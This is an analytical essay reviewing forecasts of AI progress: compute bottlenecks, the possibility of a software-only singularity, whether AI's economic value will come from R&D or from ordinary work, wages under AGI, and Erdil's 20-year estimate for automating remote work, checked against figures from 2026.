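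Demand was harder to estimate. If every programmer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta reportedly could, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Token counts at Google and worldwide had been growing about tenfold a year. If token counts and supply kept growing at the same rates, demand would nearly triple relative to supply each year. But Emberson and Sevilla acknowledged that the need for compute may be growing more slowly than token counts, because a token from a small model counts the same as one from a large model.

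Supply has since grown somewhat faster than Emberson and Sevilla expected. In November 2026 Jason Li reported for Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Even the 4.6-fold growth is less than half the rate they gave for demand. They expected a shortage to raise the price of the largest models, while everyday users moved to smaller ones that would soon be as good as the best models of 2026. So the price of any given capability could fall even during a shortage.

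### Could AI improve itself on a fixed stock of chips?

A software-only singularity would make chip supply much less important, at least for a time. AI systems would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or smarter automated researchers, who would find still better algorithms. This is hypothetical, and David Owen and Lynette Bye judged in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research.

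Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a software-only singularity was unlikely. Earlier Epoch work had put the odds at roughly even, assuming that research needed only researchers' effort. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if neither can easily replace the other, a fixed stock of chips will eventually limit progress, however many AI researchers there are. Erdil and Barnett noted that AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of the fields they compared, and that decades of better programming tools had not caused an explosion in research. That evidence predates current coding agents, though faster coding does not necessarily mean faster discovery.

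How soon the chips become a limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI, so they borrowed an estimate of 0.7 from a 2014 study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. They wrote that, at this value, the acceleration would end before software became ten times more efficient.

They did not show the calculation. Tom Davidson tried to reconstruct it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

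speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. An elasticity of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.4. With compute fixed, ten times as much research labour then makes progress 2.4 times faster, and a thousand times as much makes it 4.9 times faster. Even unlimited labour gives less than a sixfold speed-up. The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity:

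| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Maximum speed-up with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

Davidson thought the manufacturing figure was a poor guide. In such studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while a singularity would change it by many factors of ten. The studies measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input would grow.

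He also found a maximum speed-up below ten implausible, because unlimited superintelligent researchers could stop bad experiments early, learn more from small ones and optimise every piece of software. He preferred a range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could instead accept the lower maximum.

The formula also fits the past poorly. Compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, far more than the number of researchers. At an elasticity of 0.7, extra compute should by now be almost useless without more people, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their research budgets on it. A defender could reply that the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that the number of those companies can run has not grown much. Davidson anticipated this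 reply and thought the number had fallen over the past decade without slowing software progress.

Josephson (2025) took the other side in a guest essay, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concluding that a software-only singularity would be harder to achieve than it might seem. His team at the University of Chicago looked for compute-dependent advances, which help only when a model has a lot of compute. On a small model with 165 million parameters, three advances that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The team estimated from earlier publications that the gain from the transformer is 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson guessed that compute-dependent advances accounted for about 99% of past gains.

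His experiments give this conclusion little support. His team tested only one compute-dependent advance, multi-query attention, and measured its effect on training, though it is meant to save memory at inference. Critics also objected that researchers had first demonstrated the transformer, and the other large advances Josephson named, in runs of around 10^19 FLOP, about a ten-millionth of a leading training run in 2025. If researchers can predict from small runs how a benefit will grow, they can find such advances without many more chips. Josephson replied to Davidson that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outsiders can get.

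But this objection applies only to finding advances. If the benefits of those advances grow with scale, companies also need larger training runs to get them, and some of what researchers measure as software progress may come from more compute.

### How much of software progress is really software?

Anson Ho addressed this problem in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also for Epoch AI. His best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The error bars on the published estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One of his own papers had assumed that every company's software is equally good at any moment. Parker Whitfill showed that without this assumption, the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

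If software became ten times more efficient every year, it would have become a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho doubted that the differences in their algorithms could explain so much, and thought that much of the gain came from data. Companies now filter their training text heavily, pay for expert examples and train on the output of other models. An early experiment in training on another model's output produced a smaller version of the language model BERT with 97% of its abilities for 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute already used to train the original, which accounts for part of the apparent gain.

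Ho's other explanation was that some advances become more valuable as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper led by Hans Gundlach, compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 26 times more efficient with 3 × 10^16. At 10^23 FLOP, the projected gain is more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from switching to the transformer and better balancing model size and training data. If so, companies could have made years of measured "software progress" largely by applying two old ideas in ever larger training runs. Ho was cautious about this because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a factor of 100,000 below the projection.

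These findings affect the singularity debate in opposite directions. Forecasters usually ask how much more efficient software becomes when the total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, the feedback loop accelerates; otherwise it fades. Existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, and some assume software progress of only threefold a year. Ho wrote that a tenfold rate would raise those estimates several times over. By his own definition it would only about double them, but that could still push them past the threshold.

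However, the gains that the same models attribute to researchers may have come from larger training runs, and those gains would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. Ho could not say which correction is larger because nobody has measured how much of the progress depends on scale. Better data might also get around the limit. AI models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought data explained this better than scale did. AI researchers might also find advances that need no extra compute, though he suspected that people would have found some already if this were easy.

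On balance, he thought a software-only singularity was less likely than he had before, but he still gave about a 15% chance to software improving by five orders of magnitude within a year. Davidson had given 10–40% for almost the same event, so they disagree more about the reasons than the odds.

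## Will AI's value come from research or from ordinary work, and how soon?

Erdil and Barnett, who doubted that a software-only singularity would happen, argued more broadly in their 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's economic value would come from ordinary jobs, with research and development (R&D) contributing much less. Erdil also estimated that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. AI companies' revenue in 2026 fits the claim about ordinary work fairly well. Current trends suggest that remote work will be fully automated sooner than Erdil estimated, but it is too early to rule out his date.

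### The case against research

The essay was a reply to three AI executives. Dario Amodei had listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which were research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AI to cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman compared AI to the transistor, which spread into every part of the economy, but thought AI's effect on science was likely to "surpass everything else".

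Erdil and Barnett began with US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of the rise came from giving workers more machines, buildings and other capital. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 of those points to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett added another 0.2 for public R&D, bringing the total for R&D to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of all labour productivity growth. The rest of total factor productivity growth came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

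This method leaves out of R&D's contribution the machines that firms buy only because someone has invented them. A rough correction, from standard growth theory, is to divide R&D's contribution by labour's share of income. If that share is 60%, the contribution rises from 0.4 to about 0.7 points, which is still only about a third of the total.

In the United States, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and they estimated that 1% more R&D raises it by about a fifth as much. At these rates, doubling labour would raise output by about 50%, while doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. They accepted that an AI able to do only R&D would still add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But they expected companies to use most of their AI outside R&D, because the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour, and firms capture only part of the benefit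 of their own research.

Erdil and Barnett also thought research would be hard to automate. The O*NET database lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. They judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among them. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argued that an AI able to do all 14 could already do most ordinary jobs. They therefore expected AI to replace a large share of ordinary workers before it took over research, and public opinion to change long before any explosion in science.

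The argument fits medical science well because so much of that work happens in a laboratory. But AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so it could be automated much earlier.

### Objections from the forums

Critics on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that R&D's past share of growth would predict its future share. Good researchers are scarce, take decades to train and get tired, and AI would remove these limits. The essay's figures for extra labour and R&D also describe only modest changes, the same weakness Davidson saw in the manufacturing estimate.

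Other critics argued that AI research might be automated early because its workers earn very high salaries, few regulations protect their jobs, and AI companies understand the work better than any other. They added that research can tolerate errors, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The salary argument is a good one. Erdil and Barnett looked at total wages, but while AI systems that can replace workers are scarce and expensive to run, a company will use them where each one saves the most money.

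Another objection was that GDP misses much of the value of a cure for cancer. In the comments, one of the two authors replied that the essay compared effects on economic output. He added that technological progress requires more than R&D, including infrastructure, tools and many other workers to run experiments and spread the results. His reply is a reasonable defence of the economic claim, but it doesn't address social value, and the essay had denied that R&D would be the most "socially or economically valuable" use of AI.

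### Did research come first?

In 2026 AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics, while people still did most ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett had predicted what looks like the opposite order, but they had also named theorem-proving as a task that needs only abstract reasoning, and had written that reasoning models were best suited to such tasks. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, which makes it easy to train models with RL. The proofs show that AI can move quickly through research that consists mostly of reasoning, but not that it can do a whole research job, including choosing what to study.

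Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest that this choice is still difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI companies' own research is harder to reconcile with the essay. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised a study of Anthropic by METR, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The evidence is difficult to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment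 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If METR is right, AI has substantially sped up research at one leading company before replacing a large share of ordinary workers. Erdil and Barnett expected a large acceleration in science only after AI had mastered "messy and complex" real-world work. Their claim about full automation is still unresolved, because AI has fully automated neither research nor the rest of the economy.

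They did better on where the money would come from. They advised AI companies to build agents for standard office work instead of "Nobel Laureate"-level assistants for scientists. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) suggested that coding agents may have driven the jump in AI revenue in 2026. Coding is ordinary work for millions of people, but it is also a large part of AI research, so these sales don't clearly show which view is right.

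### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett had already asked what would happen to wages if AI could do every job. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work. He treated AGIs as extra workers in a standard model of the economy:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here Y is output, A is technology, L is labour (human and AI), and K is capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

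wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

Suppose that labour's exponent, a, is 0.6 and capital's, b, is 0.4. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 16% of its old level. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage returns to where it started. But the supply of land is fixed. If land has an exponent of 0.1, leaving 0.55 for labour and 0.35 for capital, the same 100-fold growth in labour and capital cuts wages by 37%, unless technology improves enough to make up for it.

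Barnett thought that better technology might keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In a human economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence because workers would starve and labour would become scarce, but AGIs would need only enough to pay for their energy. He put the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

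He also rejected the common reassurance that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Comparative advantage means that people gain from trade with AGIs, but they may still not earn enough to eat.

One critic objected that AI is a tool, and so belongs with capital, which has raised wages since the Industrial Revolution. This describes AI that still needs people to work with it well, but Barnett's definition of AGI excludes such AI. It is harder to judge how much fixed resources matter. Owners of land and other natural resources receive only a small share of income today. If output roughly doubles whenever labour and capital double, a growing number of AGIs need not push wages down.

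Restrepo (2025) modelled an economy of this kind in *We Won't be Missed*. In the model, a person's wage approaches, in the long run, the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Adding compute does not by itself lower that wage, which could be above or below subsistence. Barnett's long-run forecast therefore depends on scarce resources eventually mattering much more than they do now, which is plausible but very hard to date.

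He was forecasting wages, not welfare, since people can also live on investments, government payments and charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, later argued that most people would probably become much better off even as wages collapsed. They founded Mechanize, so they had a commercial interest in this view. Whether most people would become better off also depends on who owns the investments.

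*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compared ways to share the gains by how much control over capital they give citizens. A universal basic income gives citizens cash but little control. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds shares for them. Universal basic capital gives them their own shares and, at the extreme, could give them switches to shut down the machines they own. Control matters because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour might stop paying them. But Trammell and Ho noted that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. They did not recommend one scheme.

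### How Erdil arrived at 20 years

In April 2025, Erdil looked for a trend that would show when AI could do all remote work. He chose Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia publishes it every quarter and sells chips to most of the industry. His reasoning went as follows:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That makes about $7.4 trillion a year.
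2. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Other countries have fewer such jobs, so he reduced this to $20 trillion.
3. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years.
4. Fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth rate fell about tenfold. Erdil assumed that Nvidia's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling.

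Nvidia needed about seven doublings. If the first takes a year and growth slows as Erdil assumed, the seventh takes more than eight years and all seven together take 26 years. He argued that any reasonable rate of slowdown would give a forecast of decades.

He based a second estimate on the human brain. He expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced, and put one brain at 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^25 for everyone alive. If chip prices kept falling, a world that spent $10 trillion a year on data centres would have about ten times that much computing power in 20 years. He took 20 years as a reasonable default, in line with his median estimate, and gave a 30% chance to the full automation of remote work within ten.

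The brain estimate is very loose. Most people do not work remotely, so AI might need to match far fewer brains. The date also depends on how fast compute grows. By Erdil's figures, the total computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips needed to grow about 2,000-fold to match all human brains. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Jason Li reported for the world's AI compute in 2026, this would take about eight years rather than 20.

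### Who answered him?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with a different extrapolation, based on AI companies' revenue. He estimated that this was about $20 billion in 2025 and tripling every year, and guessed that AI might add ten times as much to GDP as the companies earned. On that basis, about $600 billion of revenue would correspond to a fifth of the US economy, and revenue would reach that level in 2029 if the trend held. He put the chance of growth at least that fast at roughly 35%. He thought this showed that very short timelines were plausible, but that growth could still slow and leave the date far in the future.

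His reply exposes a weakness in Erdil's threshold, which required Nvidia's revenue to equal the entire wage bill for remote work. If AI did that work for a tenth of the wages, Nvidia's revenue would need to double about three fewer times. Another critic pointed out that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not how much work AI does.

Erdil cited AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, as an example of very short timelines. In December 2025 the group released a new model that extrapolates the length of coding tasks AI can complete. With middle values for the model's inputs, AI surpasses the best human coders in December 2031, about five years later than in the group's old model. The group had previously left out the compute needed for experiments and had not properly allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. Erdil had stressed the need for experimental compute,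 but accounting for it delays the new model's date by only about a year. The group's date and Erdil's are not directly comparable, because the group was forecasting a narrower milestone than AI doing all remote work.

By May 2026, the debate had shifted to who had the burden of proof. Schubert (2026) argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that AI revenue was growing so fast that anyone who expected very long timelines now had to explain why this growth would slow dramatically. In the comments, Epoch's Josh You wrote that Anthropic's growth had ruled out the possibility that language models were just another technology on the scale of the internet or smartphones. Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic, replied that nobody can extrapolate a trend without explaining what causes it. Erdil had an explanation for why growth might eventually speed up, but he expected this to happen only after AI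 had automated much of the economy.

### His premises against the figures for 2026

Erdil observed that Nvidia's annualised revenue was growing linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter. It has since grown faster than that. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Annualised revenue rose from $228 billion to $463 billion, while the linear trend would have given about $308 billion.

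He also wrote that AI's annual revenue per H100-equivalent (the computing power of one H100 chip) had stayed near $10,000 since ChatGPT's release and might fall by 2030. This was probably wrong as well. You and Bye put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $105 billion in August 2026, a 16-fold rise. If the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold a year over those 19 months, it rose only about 4.5-fold in total. It would have had to grow nearly sixfold a year to match the rise in revenue.

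The industry as a whole gained less, because the two companies increased their market share. Anthropic also counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its cut. But annualising a good month doesn't explain all of the growth. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported that Anthropic brought in more revenue in those three months than its annualised rate of $9 billion at the start of the year.

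It is still unclear whether growth will slow as Erdil expected. You and Bye noticed signs of a slowdown within 2026, although their dates and figures were uncertain. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). At that rate, its revenue would double in about 15 months, compared with 12 months at the past year's rate and about 17 months under Erdil's assumption.

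We cannot yet tell from the evidence whether his forecast fits better than steady growth. Nvidia's revenue will reach about $7 trillion a year by late 2030 if it keeps doubling every year, or about $2 trillion if growth slows by 30% with each doubling.

Erdil's basic extrapolation has held up well. Nvidia's revenue is still on course to reach $20 trillion around 2032 if growth does not slow. A similar calculation by You and Bye, which they call "very naive", finds that AI companies' revenue would equal the current world economy in about six years if it kept tripling each year. Neither trend suggests that remote work will be fully automated by 2027 or 2028, but both have now continued for long enough that the probability of the ten-year outcome should be higher than the 30% Erdil gave it.

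He had also argued that no benchmark measured the ability to automate remote work. Perhaps the closest substitute is METR's time horizon, which was already available when he wrote. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that pace it would reach a month of full-time work before the end of 2027. But these are mostly software tasks with answers that METR can check, and if a model fails half the time, someone still has to find the failures. Erdil's date depends on how quickly AI improves at the remaining work, for which there is no comparable trend.
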